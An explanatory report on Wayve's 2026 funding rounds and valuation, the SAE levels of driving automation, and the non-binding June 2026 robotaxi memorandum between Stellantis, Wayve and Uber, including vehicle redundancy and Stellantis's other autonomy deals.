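# Wayve's 2026 funding and its robotaxi partnership with Stellantis and Uber

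## What is Wayve, and what is a Level 4 robotaxi?

Wayve is a London company that develops software for driving cars. It licenses the software to carmakers under the name AI Driver and does not build cars itself. Since September 2026 the software has also driven a small number of Uber rides in London, with a licensed driver at the wheel. In February 2026 Wayve announced a funding round of $1.2 billion. In June it signed a non-binding agreement with Uber and with Stellantis, the group that makes Peugeot, Fiat, Jeep and Vauxhall cars, to explore a worldwide Level 4 robotaxi service. A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. An engineering standard defines "Level 4" fairly exactly, but press releases and news reports often use the term loosely.

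### The levels of driving automation

The levels run from 0 to 5 and come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a joint document by the engineers' association SAE International and the international standards body ISO. Each level describes how a person and the system divide the driving. Driving here means steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to what happens on the road, but not choosing the destination or route.

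A commuter drives from a village in south-west Germany, along the autobahn and into the middle of Stuttgart. At Level 0 she does all the driving. Her car may sound a warning when she drifts out of lane, or brake hard just before a collision, but such momentary help does not count as automation under the standard. At Level 1 the system handles either the steering or the speed (adaptive cruise control is the usual example), and she does everything else.

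At Level 2, the system controls steering and speed at the same time. The driver remains responsible for the car and must watch the road the whole way, because the system can recognise and respond to only some events. When it misses one, the driver must step in immediately. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving, which settles most cases.

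Carmakers use the labels L2+ and L2++ for more capable Level 2 driver assistance. Stellantis uses L2++ for hands-free, supervised driving on both city streets and highways. An L2++ system could in principle take the commuter from her village to her office without her touching the wheel, provided that she watched the road throughout. These labels are not part of the SAE scheme, under which an L2++ car is still Level 2. SAE rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because they obscure how driving tasks are divided between the driver and the system.

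Level 3 is the first level at which the commuter may look away from the road. The system does all the driving within its operational design domain, a set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz Level 3 system, works at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle, when the temperature is above 4 degrees Celsius, according to *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026). On the autobahn part of her trip, the commuter could read her email. As the car approached its exit, the system would alert her with enough time to respond, and she would have to take over. She would also have to react to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension, even without an alert. Falling asleep would not change the system's level or her responsibility to take over.

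At Level 4 nobody has that job. The system does all the driving within its conditions and handles its own failures by bringing the car to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition. For example, it might pull onto the hard shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call roadside assistance. The commuter is a passenger and can sleep. If her car had a Level 4 system for motorways only, it would prompt her to resume driving near the exit and would stop safely by itself if she did not wake up. A Level 4 robotaxi would drive her entire trip, as long as the village, the autobahn and the city were all within its permitted area. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, and in any weather, that an ordinary driver could reasonably manage. Robotaxi services keep to defined areas, so they are Level 4 at most.

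SAE International defines these roles in technical terms and leaves legal responsibility to each country's law. Up to Level 2, the technical and legal roles mostly match, since the person who supervises is the driver. At Level 3, the law has to specify who is responsible for a crash that happens while the person is allowed to look away. At Level 4, a passenger has no driving duties, so responsibility for the driving has to rest with someone else, normally a company.

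### Why L2++ and Level 4 can look the same

L2++ and Level 4 cars differ in whether the journey depends on the person in the front. Someone in the back seat could easily miss the difference, because both cars steer themselves, stop at red lights and edge round a parked van, and the person in the front may not touch anything for the whole trip.

*Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a licensed driver sits behind the wheel during Wayve's London rides, ready to intervene. The system can still count as Level 4, although this supervision resembles Level 2, because the SAE standard bases the level on what the manufacturer designed the finished system to do. A system intended for Level 4 use stays Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver must supervise it. Wayve can therefore properly use the label now if it intends the London software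 eventually to run with the front seat empty. The label describes that intention and is not evidence that the rides will soon be driverless. SAE International is explicit that no complete set of tests exists that could confirm a system's level.

A higher level also does not mean a harder driving task. Airport shuttles on fenced-off tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because little can get in their way. Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, handles only limited motorway driving, while the Level 2 assistance that Wayve is to supply to Mercedes-Benz will handle both city streets and motorways. Judging what a system can do therefore requires knowing the roads, speeds and weather it can handle, as well as its level.

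The two kinds of system also need very different proof. With L2++, a regulator or carmaker has to show that the software and an attentive person are safe together. With Level 4 the software has to be safe alone, and the car needs backup braking, steering and power so that one broken part does not leave it helpless. Some invented numbers give an idea of the gap. Suppose that a system makes one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 kilometres. A commuter who drives that distance in a year has to catch one mistake a year. A fleet of 100 taxis that each cover 200 kilometres a day will make two such mistakes every day, with nobody in the driver's seat to catch them. (The commuter's position is not entirely comfortable either, since people are bad at staying alert for something that happens once a year.)

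This matters for Wayve because it hopes to move from supervised systems to driverless ones. Stellantis describes its L2++ project with Wayve as a foundation that can evolve towards higher levels of automation. The shared software may well help. However, a good record under supervision doesn't show how the car would have fared if the supervisor hadn't stepped in.

### Who does what in a robotaxi service

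A robotaxi service involves at least five separate jobs. Somebody has to make the car, and somebody has to make the driving software. A fleet operator has to buy or lease the cars, then charge, clean, repair and insure them. Somebody has to attract riders, run the app, set prices, take payments and handle complaints. Staff in a control room have to help cars that get stuck, for instance at a blocked road or confusing roadworks.

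Under the SAE standard, a remote assistant can support a Level 4 car, but the car cannot rely on that person to take over driving when something fails. A system that sometimes needs someone in a control room to do that is Level 3. A company that advertises Level 4 service is therefore committing to cars that can reach safety without help from the control room.

The June agreement assigns three of the five jobs. Stellantis is to design and build the cars on what it calls its L4-Ready Platforms, with the sensors and backup systems already in place (Stellantis, 2026). Wayve is to supply the driving software, and Uber is to offer the cars to riders through its app. The announcement does not specify who will own the fleet, maintain it or provide remote help, though it lists vehicle procurement among the subjects for future agreements. Whoever owns the fleet will have to pay for the cars before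 they earn any fares, and will bear the loss if they sit idle.

The three companies have not yet tested this division of work on the road. The London service carries Uber's customers in Ford Mustang Mach-Es running Wayve's software, and uses no Stellantis vehicles.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, instead does most of the jobs itself. It buys cars from established manufacturers but develops its own software and sensors, provides its own remote help and has its own ride-hailing app. It also uses fleet contractors in some places and takes bookings through Uber in a few cities. By July 2026 it offered paid rides in about a dozen cities, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Doing so much in-house is expensive, but it lets Waymo decide when and where to launch. Wayve avoids most of that expense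 but depends on partners for cars and customers.

### Wayve before 2026

Amar Shah and Alex Kendall founded Wayve in August 2017, when both were machine-learning researchers at the University of Cambridge. The university's Department of Engineering traces Wayve's groundwork to Kendall's doctorate in computer vision and robotics under Roberto Cipolla. Shah was the first chief executive, and Kendall took over when Shah left in 2020.

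Most developers at the time split driving into separate problems (perceiving the surroundings, locating the car on a detailed map, planning a path, controlling the vehicle), and engineers wrote much of the software for each by hand. Wayve instead proposed to train a single neural network to drive from sensor data, an approach known as end-to-end learning. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalls hundreds of meetings in which people from the industry objected that such a system would be unsafe, or that nobody could understand what it was doing. He replies that engineers now have good tools for examining these networks, and that it is naive to expect every action of a complex intelligent machine to be traceable to a single line of code.

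Customers still have this objection to some extent. Nissan plans to use Wayve's software, and Claims Journal reports that in 2026 its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the software the "most advanced" but also "difficult to peer into".

Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes a first system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections by a safety driver. Using less than 40 hours of driving data, which employees collected around Cambridge, a model could soon drive round the block and obey traffic lights. Wayve raised $20 million in 2019 and moved its base to London, where it has tested cars with safety drivers since 2020. Kendall considers London one of the hardest places to drive because of its narrow streets, parked cars and pedestrians who step out without warning. Delivery vans from partners such as the supermarket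 Asda and the online grocer Ocado later supplied more data. Wayve raised another $200 million in January 2022.

Wayve raised $1.05 billion in May 2024 (Wayve, 2025). The Japanese investment group SoftBank led the round, and Nvidia and Microsoft also took part. Prakash (2024), in *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion*, describes it as a record for a European AI company. Wayve's earlier rounds had raised about $300 million in total. Uber also became a shareholder in 2024.

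Wayve spent the following months taking the software abroad. It began testing in San Francisco at the end of 2024, where the cars had to drive on the right instead of the left, and opened a hub near Stuttgart in March 2025 and another in Japan in April. That September it gave journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo, where Kendall said it had first driven four months earlier. Nissan had by then agreed to put the software into its cars as driver assistance from 2027. Wayve and Uber had also announced a robotaxi trial in London, after the British government brought forward the start of self-driving pilots to spring 2026. At the end of 2025, Wayve had yet to carry a paying Uber passenger.

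### 2026 in dates

- 25 February: Wayve announces its $1.2 billion round, at a valuation of $8.6 billion with the new money included, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Wayve as the UK Self-Driving Firm Secures US$1.5 Billion* (2026). Uber promises more, subject to milestones.
- 15 April: The chip companies AMD and Arm, with Qualcomm's venture arm, add $60 million, as Symcox (2026), in *AMD, Arm & Qualcomm extend Wayve's Series D beyond $1.2bn*, reports.
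- 17 June: Stellantis, Wayve and Uber announce their non-binding agreement on Level 4 robotaxis.
- 3 September: Wayve (2026) and Uber start supervised rides for the public in London.
- 22 September: Wayve and Mercedes-Benz announce a production contract for driver assistance, with the first cars due within two years, Popa reports.
- 23 October: Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia are to work with the French government on deploying self-driving cars in France, according to Popa (2026), in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars*.
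- 9 November: The cloud company CoreWeave announces a multiyear contract to supply Wayve with computing power for training and testing its models, as reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Agrees to Supply Cloud Computing for Wayve's AI Driver*.

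## How much did Wayve raise in 2026, and from whom?

Wayve raised about $1.26 billion in 2026. It raised $1.2 billion in a funding round on 25 February, at a valuation of $8.6 billion, and $60 million from the chip companies AMD, Arm and Qualcomm on 15 April. Uber has also promised roughly $300 million if Wayve reaches certain milestones, and many reports include this in their total of $1.5 billion.

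Wayve appears to have raised no new capital since the April investment. The June agreement with Stellantis and Uber was not a funding round. In July Wayve's employees sold $85 million of shares, but the company received none of the money. Koopman (2026), in *Wayve hands London private market 'major boost' with $85m share sale*, explains that staff sold approved investors shares they already held. According to Young (2026), in *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale*, it was the first employee sale on the London Stock Exchange's Private Securities Market, which allows occasional trading in private companies' shares. Such a sale lets employees turn part of their pay into cash before the company goes public. Kendall told Reuters in February that Wayve still planned to go public in the long term but had a lot of work to do first.

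### The investors

Start-ups label their main funding rounds by letter, and the February round was Wayve's Series D. The investment firms Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led it. Lead investors normally negotiate the share price, which the others then accept. *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* (2026), a press release available from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, also names five institutions that put in new money: the pension plan itself, the fund managers Baillie Gifford and Schroders Capital, the venture firm Icehouse Ventures, and the state-owned British Business Bank.

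The remaining investors do business with Wayve or hope to. Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber were already shareholders (Vimal, 2026, *Wayve raises $1.2bn Series D to scale robotaxi plans*). Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis invested alongside them.

All three lead investors already owned shares in Wayve. Eclipse and Balderton first invested in 2019, and SoftBank led the 2024 round. They knew the company well when they agreed the price, but a high price also raised the value of their existing shares. Institutions investing for the first time are a better check on the price because they had no older shares to revalue. The British Business Bank is only partly a new investor. Financial IT's *British Business Bank Invests £25M in Wayve* traces the bank's first, indirect stake to a 2019 investment in one of Balderton's funds.

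### What $8.6 billion means

Wayve's $8.6 billion valuation is post-money, so it includes the $1.2 billion that investors had just paid in. Without that money, they valued Wayve at $7.4 billion. The new shares made up about 14% of the company.

Existing shareholders ended up with a smaller part of a more valuable company. A 1% stake in Wayve was worth $74 million on paper before the round. Afterwards the same shares were about 0.86% of a company valued at $8.6 billion, so they were still worth about $74 million. If the chip companies paid the same price in April, their combined $60 million bought about 0.7% of Wayve.

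A valuation of this kind is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, and it can overstate what a private company is worth. Venture investors usually buy shares with extra rights, such as getting their money back first if somebody buys the company at a low price. Ordinary shares lack those rights and may be worth less. Wayve has not published the terms of its Series D.

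The employee sale in July offers some evidence on this point. Koopman reports that it also valued Wayve at $8.6 billion, which suggests that investors were willing to pay close to the February price for employees' shares. But the sale covered only about 1% of the company, and the unchanged price may have been carried over from the earlier round.

### Where the $1.5 billion comes from

In February, Uber invested in the Series D and committed further "milestone-based capital" to support robotaxi deployments over several years, according to Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised Uber. Wayve's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, include that further money in the $1.5 billion but apply the $8.6 billion valuation only to the $1.2 billion round.

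Neither law firm gives a figure for Uber's conditional money. The $300 million comes from subtracting $1.2 billion from $1.5 billion, and since both numbers are rounded, the real amount could be some way above or below it. The companies have not disclosed the milestones, a timetable, or what Uber will receive for each payment.

In the press release, Kendall describes the whole $1.5 billion as "secured", which overstates its certainty because Uber's milestone payments depend on work still to be done. Uber is investing to support Wayve-powered cars on its network, so the milestones probably concern putting those cars into service. Reuters reported in February that Kendall expected deployments with Uber in 10 cities during 2026. The press release mentions plans for more than 10 markets but gives no date for reaching them. It is not publicly known whether the supervised London rides that began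 in September triggered a payment.

Uber may also have to spend a lot on the cars. Under the plan announced in February, it would own and operate the fleet, but the June agreement doesn't settle who would own and operate the Stellantis cars.

### Lifetime totals

Reports of how much Wayve has raised since 2017 give either $2.5 billion or $2.8 billion. The difference is Uber's conditional money:

| Funding | Amount | Running total |
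|---|---:|---:|
| Rounds before 2024 | about $0.30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Series C, May 2024 | $1.05 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Series D, February 2026 | $1.20 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Chip companies, April 2026 | $0.06 billion | $2.61 billion |
| Uber's conditional money | about $0.30 billion | $2.91 billion |

In February the total was therefore about $2.55 billion without Uber's promise and $2.85 billion with it. Reuters reported $2.8 billion, explicitly including the promise. By early December the best estimate of the money Wayve had received was about $2.6 billion. It could be somewhat higher, because Uber separately invested an undisclosed sum in 2024, as Reuters reported in 2025, and may since have paid for some milestones.

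Wayve's 2024 and 2026 rounds alone total $2.25 billion, so the lifetime total of $1.5 billion given in The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* and Tech Monitor's *Wayve raises $1.2bn in Series D funding for global autonomous vehicle rollout* is wrong. The Next Web's article also gives the Series D total as $1.2 billion after the April investment, but the $60 million was additional.

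In the press release, Heidi Alexander, Britain's transport secretary, welcomes an investment of £1.5 billion, but the correct figure is $1.5 billion. UKTN's *Wayve secures $8.6bn valuation from massive Series D investment* (2026) converts the $1.2 billion round to £888 million. At that rate, $1.5 billion is about £1.1 billion.

### Who paid how much

Most of the individual amounts are undisclosed. The exception is the British Business Bank, which invested £25 million (about $34 million). That is less than 3% of the round, but Financial IT describes it as one of the bank's largest direct investments in a company. Only the combined total of $60 million is public for the April investment.

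Nvidia took part in Wayve's Series D, but neither company has disclosed how much Nvidia invested. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to "evaluate" a $500 million investment in Wayve's next round, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but such a letter did not oblige it to invest. Reports from 2025 are therefore not evidence that Nvidia paid $500 million. That amount would have been 42% of the round, leaving $700 million for the 13 other named investors. This is possible, but nothing in the press release suggests it, and the release names three other firms as leads.

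The size of each investor's stake is also mostly unknown. The company-data site Endole lists SoftBank Group as a "person with significant control" of Wayve. In British company law, this usually means an investor holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or can appoint most of the board. The listing does not give SoftBank's exact stake after the 2026 round.

### What Wayve needs the money for

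When Wayve raised the Series D, it still had the "vast majority" of the $1.05 billion it raised in 2024, Kendall told Reuters. He called the new money a war chest, to show that Wayve could afford to launch products and maintain them for decades. A car that goes on sale in 2027 may still be on the road in the 2040s, and its maker doesn't want the supplier of its driving software to go bankrupt in the meantime. The money may therefore be valuable to Wayve partly because it reassures carmakers during contract negotiations.

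Wayve's accounts at Companies House, Britain's company register, are consistent with what Kendall said, but they are old. Wayve lost £23.5 million before tax in the year to August 2022 and £41.1 million the following year, when it had no revenue, according to City AM's *Wayve*. In the year to August 2024 the loss grew to £62 million and revenue was still not material, according to Tech.eu's *Wayve sees leap in headcount to 650, amid expansion into new markets* (2025). By then Wayve had received the Series C money and held £887 million in cash.

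At a loss of £62 million a year, that cash would have lasted about 14 years. But Wayve grew from 263 employees in August 2024 to about 650 by the following July. By mid-2026 it had roughly 1,200, according to *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation* (Prior, 2026). If losses grew in line with staff, they would now be around £280 million a year, and £887 million would last about three years. This is a crude estimate, since salaries are only part of the cost and Wayve may now have some income from carmakers, but it makes the decision to raise more money early easier to understand.

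Wayve's next accounts should replace such guesswork. They run to the end of December 2025 and are due by 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's *WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD*. They will cover the company's expansion into Germany and Japan, but not the Series D.

Besides salaries, Wayve has to pay for computing power. EconoTimes reports that the November contract with CoreWeave gives Wayve access to Nvidia's Blackwell processors. CoreWeave attributes the demand for computing power to long training runs and safety evaluations. Silvius Rus, Wayve's senior vice president of engineering, said the company deploys only models that outperform those already on the road. Wayve therefore has to pay to test even the models it rejects. The announcement gives no price, so it is unclear how much of the 2026 funding will go to computing.

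The $60 million from the chip companies has the narrower purpose of helping Wayve adapt the AI Driver to different makers' chips and bring it into production, according to Awan (2026) in *AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures invest US$60m in Wayve*.

### Investors who are also customers or suppliers

Nine of Wayve's 2026 investors have a commercial interest in its software beyond the value of their shares:

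| Investor | Connection with Wayve |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Makes processors for training the software and for running it in cars |
| Microsoft | Supplies cloud computing through Azure |
| AMD, Arm | Make or design chips on which the AI Driver could run |
| Qualcomm | Is preparing a package of its car chips and the AI Driver |
| Uber | Offers rides in cars that run the software |
| Nissan | Signed a production contract in 2025 |
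| Mercedes-Benz | Signed a production contract in September 2026 |
| Stellantis | Is developing driver assistance with Wayve; signed the non-binding robotaxi agreement |

Such investors may know more about the software than a pension fund does. A carmaker can try it in its own cars, have its engineers ride along, and compare it with rival systems. If the carmaker then buys shares, that is an informed endorsement. But a company can also invest to win business or secure a supply, and then the investment is weaker evidence of the software's quality.

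Suppliers that invest in Wayve can get some of their money back as sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia invests $100 million in Wayve, and Wayve spends $30 million of it renting Nvidia processors from a cloud company. The cloud company uses part of that $30 million to pay for the processors, so the investment effectively costs Nvidia less than $100 million. The CoreWeave contract fits this pattern, especially as Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave. Microsoft could benefit in a similar way from Wayve's spending on Azure. But the CoreWeave contract also shows that Wayve is free to buy computing from a company outside its published list of investors.

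Chips inside cars work differently, because the carmaker buys them. A prototype Nissan robotaxi running the AI Driver has two Nvidia Thor processors, according to The Next Web. If cars like it sell well, Nvidia gains whether or not its Wayve shares do. This also explains why competing chip companies would all invest. The Next Web sees their stakes as a commercial signal, since a carmaker can now choose Wayve without tying itself to one chip supplier. That seems right as a signal of compatibility, but the $60 million is a small sum for three companies of this size and weak evidence that the software can drive safely on its own. Arm is also not fully independent of the earlier investors, because SoftBank is its main shareholder, as Business Weekly's *Wayve raises fresh Series D cash to boost haul to $8.8bn* points out (the headline appears to confuse the valuation with the money raised, and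 gets the valuation wrong).

The main worry with carmakers is that they may favour a company they partly own, rather than that their money will return to them. Nissan signed its production contract in 2025 and invested in February 2026, so it cannot have chosen the software to protect its Series D shares. Mercedes-Benz invested first, in February, and signed a production contract in September, though the two companies had already worked together on the technology for several years, according to Business Quarter's *Wayve secures Mercedes autonomous driving production deal* (2026). A carmaker that puts faulty software into its cars risks recalls, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, which would probably cost far more than a small stake in Wayve is worth.

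A carmaker might also invest in Wayve as insurance. Reuters lists Stellantis with General Motors and Ford among the carmakers that gave up expensive self-driving projects. Buying a small stake in Wayve is a much cheaper way to stay involved, and a carmaker can do it without believing that Wayve will beat its rivals. Without knowing the amounts, outsiders cannot tell how serious each carmaker's commitment is.

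The production contracts are therefore better evidence than the carmakers' investments, although they cover driver assistance, not driverless taxis. For robotaxis, Uber's conditional money could become the most informative part of the funding. Uber, too, is paying partly to have more cars on its app, but it will pay the conditional money only when Wayve delivers. A payment for rides without a supervising driver would be much stronger evidence than the promise made in February.

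### How the valuation compares

In February 2026, the same month as Wayve's Series D, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, almost 15 times Wayve's. Unlike Wayve, Waymo was already selling driverless rides.

Moove, which owns and maintains vehicle fleets, including some of Waymo's robotaxis, raised $250 million in August 2026 at a much lower valuation than Wayve's. Moove was valued at $2.1 billion, or five times its annual recurring revenue of $420 million, according to Wamda's *Moove hits $2.1 billion valuation with $250 million Series C* (2026). The Chinese robotaxi company WeRide had revenue of about $96 million in 2025 and a fleet of 1,125 robotaxis, as S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *WeRide's 2025 revenue surges by 90% YOY with robo-taxi expansion* reports.

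According to UKTN, Wayve was the second most valuable British AI company in February, behind the voice-generation company ElevenLabs at $11 billion. Young calls Wayve's valuation the highest yet for a British AI start-up. The two may differ on what counts as British, since UKTN notes that ElevenLabs, unlike Wayve, is not based wholly in the UK.

Wayve can't be valued on a similar revenue multiple because its last reported accounts show no material revenue. Its investors are paying for licence fees they expect from carmakers and robotaxi operators later. At Moove's multiple of five, Wayve would need about $1.7 billion in annual revenue to justify its $8.6 billion valuation. If it charged a licence fee of $500 per car, a figure invented for illustration, it would need to supply software for 3.4 million new cars a year. Investors usually accept a higher multiple for software than for a business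 that buys and repairs cars, so Wayve could probably justify its valuation with fewer cars. It would still need to be in mass-market models from several large carmakers, and the first cars with its software are not due on sale until 2027.

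## What did Stellantis, Wayve and Uber agree in June 2026?

Stellantis, Wayve and Uber signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding (MoU) to explore building and running Level 4 robotaxis together. The headline of Stellantis's 17 June 2026 announcement refers to scaling robotaxis globally, but the text describes only plans to "jointly explore" them. By early December, the companies did not appear to have followed the MoU with a binding contract.

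### What each company would do

Stellantis would build the cars, Uber would offer them through its app, and Wayve would supply the driving software, which it designs to work in new cities without a detailed map of each one. All three would help fit the software to the cars, test them and bring them to cities in Europe, North America and elsewhere.

The June agreement adds a plan that involves all three companies, which were already working together in pairs. Stellantis and Wayve were developing L2++ driver assistance, and Wayve and Uber planned rides in London, Tokyo and ten other cities. Stellantis and Uber had been working since October 2025 on a robotaxi project that uses Nvidia's driving software instead of Wayve's.

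The MoU is meant to prepare for later contracts on technology development, licensing, production and vehicle procurement. Because it is non-binding, Wayve and Uber would have no claim for lost business if Stellantis dropped the project. MoUs often include a few binding clauses, for example on confidentiality, but the companies have published only a summary of this one.

Those contracts would have to settle nearly all the important commercial terms. A development contract would set out who pays to adapt Wayve's software to Stellantis's cars and who may use the data from testing. The licence would set Wayve's fee, perhaps per car or per kilometre, and might specify who pays if a software error causes a crash. Stellantis would need a production contract specifying the model and volume before it prepared a factory. The purchase contract would set out the buyer, the price, the delivery dates,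 and what happens to finished cars if the software isn't ready.

Each of these contracts is hard to sign without the others. Stellantis has little reason to prepare a factory without an order, and a buyer has little reason to order cars that the software can't yet drive. Wayve can't finish testing its software on a car that Stellantis hasn't built.

The price also depends heavily on volume, so nobody can quote a realistic one until someone commits to a number of cars. As an invented example, suppose it costs €200 million to adapt a model for driverless use. Stellantis would have to recover €40,000 per car if it sold 5,000 of them, but only €4,000 if it sold 50,000.

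### What the agreement leaves out

The announcement does not specify the number of vehicles, a launch date, a price, a city for the joint service or who would pay for development. *Stellantis, Wayve and Uber team up to develop global robotaxi services* (Vimal, 2026) points out that each company remains free to work with the others' competitors.

Some reports filled these gaps with details from other deals. According to Autocar's *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms*, Stellantis will supply vehicles for trials starting in 2026 in 10 cities, including London. The announcement mentions London and other cities only when describing Wayve and Uber's existing partnership, which uses Fords in London. Auto Express' *Stellantis, Uber and Wayve form a driverless taxi dream team* correctly notes that the companies have given no launch date or production capacity, but then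 gives a figure of 5,000 vehicles and a production date of 2028, both of which come from the 2025 project with Nvidia.

Below the announcement, Stellantis warns investors that the "contemplated transactions" may not be completed. Companies often include such warnings when announcing unfinished deals, and this one adds little to the fact that the MoU is non-binding.

The closest thing to a follow-up was an announcement on 23 October at a Paris conference on self-driving vehicles. Stellantis, Wayve and Nvidia said they would work with the French government to bring Level 4 vehicles to France and speed up their introduction across the EU. Kapela (2026), in *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s’allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes*, also counts Uber as a partner, while Popa lists only the other three companies and the government. Kapela adds that France had until then seemed left out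 of Europe's big robotaxi projects.

The French project specifies the technology in more detail than the June agreement. Radiocor's *Stellantis* reports that the project combines Stellantis's L4-Ready Platforms with Wayve's AI Driver, running on Nvidia's Hyperion and Halos OS. Hyperion is a standard set of computers and sensors for self-driving cars, and Halos OS is its safety-oriented operating software. The companies also plan to involve French suppliers and other local partners. This is some progress, since engineers need to know a car's computers and sensors before they can adapt software to it. But the project is another collaboration, and it doesn't appear to include a purchase of cars.

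### What a car needs before it can do without a driver

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup for much of the machinery. If the power steering fails, the steering wheel becomes heavy, but in most cars a steel column still connects it to the front wheels. If the brake booster fails, pushing hard on the pedal will usually still slow the car. If a camera fails, the driver can still see the road. A robotaxi may keep its steering wheel and pedals, but they don't help if nobody is in the driver's seat.

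A driverless car therefore needs a second way to do each essential thing. It can have two brake control units, each able to stop the car alone, and a steering motor with two sets of windings and separate electronics. Two power supplies feed these systems so that one burnt cable cannot cut all their power. If the main computer crashes, a second one must be able to bring the car to a safe stop, using some sensors that still work without the main computer. This duplication, which engineers call redundancy, adds cost. A car with L2++ assistance can do without much of it because a person is ready to take over.

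Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 80 km/h on a wet dual carriageway when its main braking unit fails. The car constantly checks its own systems, so it detects the fault and switches to the backup within a fraction of a second. The software then ends the trip and pulls into a safe place, such as a lay-by. Stopping in the lane would be simpler, but a lorry might hit the car from behind. New Atlas' *Uber, Wayve and Stellantis join forces to progress robotaxi technology* also describes this kind of safe stop as part of Level 4, although it wrongly gives Level 5 as the partnership's aim.

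Even a simple backup can greatly reduce the risk of a car losing its steering. If a fleet of 1,000 taxis each drove 5,000 hours a year, and the steering failed once every million hours, the fleet would have five steering failures a year. An equally reliable backup would have to work only for the minute or so that the car needs to stop, and the chance of it failing in that minute would be about one in 60 million. With these invented numbers, the fleet would lose both systems at once about every 12 million years.

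No real fleet would do nearly that well. The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently, but water in a shared connector or the same bug in both control units could disable them together. The backup might also have broken weeks earlier without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore keep the wiring separate, sometimes use two different designs, and have the car test its backups regularly. Much of the work of preparing a car for driverless use is finding what its two systems still share.

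Adding sensors to finished cars means mounting, wiring, sealing and calibrating them on each vehicle, which is practical for a few dozen test cars but slow and expensive for thousands. New Atlas infers that Stellantis has given up this approach in favour of building the sensors in. That should make the cars cheaper to produce in large numbers and easier to repair. But Stellantis has to choose the sensors early. If Wayve later finds that its software needs another one, adding it to a production car will be much harder than adding it to a prototype's roof rack.

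### Stellantis's L4-Ready Platforms

A platform is the set of parts that several car models share beneath their bodywork, including the floor, the suspension and much of the electrical system. An L4-Ready Platform is one that Stellantis has prepared for driverless software. "L4-Ready" is the company's own label, not an official approval, and the car can't drive itself without the software.

In 2025, Stellantis was using the name "AV-Ready" for a platform that it said had redundant systems and was compatible with advanced sensors (Stellantis, 2025). By June 2026 the description had changed to "embedded" sensors, which suggests that Stellantis now intends to install them itself. The company has described the redundant systems only in general terms, so outsiders can't easily judge how complete they are.

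The best-documented vehicle is a medium-sized electric van. It uses the K0 platform, which the Citroën Dispatch, Peugeot Expert, Fiat Scudo and Vauxhall Vivaro share, according to Van Reviewer's *Stellantis teams with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn on new robotaxi push*. The Peugeot e-Traveller, which Stellantis chose for its tests with Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving software, is a passenger version. Stellantis says robotaxis based on its vans could carry up to eight people. Using an existing van also saves development time, because Stellantis already knows how to build and repair it.

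Stellantis also wants to offer smaller robotaxis. The 2025 project with Nvidia included its small-car platform, STLA Small. By June 2026, Autocar was reporting on a newer platform, STLA One, which Stellantis had designed with robotaxi operators in mind. According to Auto Express' *Stellantis STLA One platform revealed as basis for 110 new cars*, the first cars to use it are due in 2027, and it will cover sizes from the Vauxhall Corsa to the Peugeot 5008. Stellantis hopes to build more than two million vehicles on it by 2035, though most of them will presumably have drivers. Robotaxis built on it would share many parts with these mass-produced cars, which would be an advantage.

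The June announcement does not specify which of these vehicles would carry Wayve's software. Auto Express wrote that the latest pictures might show purpose-built taxis, whereas in 2025 Stellantis had planned to use existing platforms. Both could be true, since a new body can sit on an existing platform.

Stellantis displayed an L4-Ready robotaxi on its stand at MOVE 2026, a transport technology show at the ExCeL centre in London on 17 and 18 June. The exhibit provides little evidence of how well the vehicle drives.

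On the morning of the announcement, Kendall and Ned Curic, Stellantis's chief engineering and technology officer, were due to appear together on a panel at the show. The panel's title described the future of autonomous driving as "software-agnostic", meaning that a car should be able to run driving software from different suppliers. Wayve describes its software as "hardware-agnostic", meaning that it can run in different makers' cars, so both companies are in effect advertising that they don't depend on each other.

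### Stellantis's other robotaxi deals

Stellantis has acted on this idea by working with several software suppliers at once. At the London show, it presented Bolt, Nvidia, Pony.ai, Uber and Wayve as its partners in autonomous driving. Bolt is an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber in Europe.

| Partners | Date announced | Driving software | Vehicles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
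| Pony.ai | 17 October 2025 | Pony.ai | Test vans, number not given | Non-binding MoU |
| Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn | October 2025 | Nvidia | 5,000 at first, from 2028 | Plan; no firm order found |
| Bolt and Pony.ai | 9 June 2026 | Pony.ai | A midsize van, number not given | Test programme |
| Wayve and Uber | 17 June 2026 | Wayve | None specified | Non-binding MoU |
| Bolt and Greater Paris | 23 October 2026 | Possibly Pony.ai | None specified | Proposal submitted to an EU programme |

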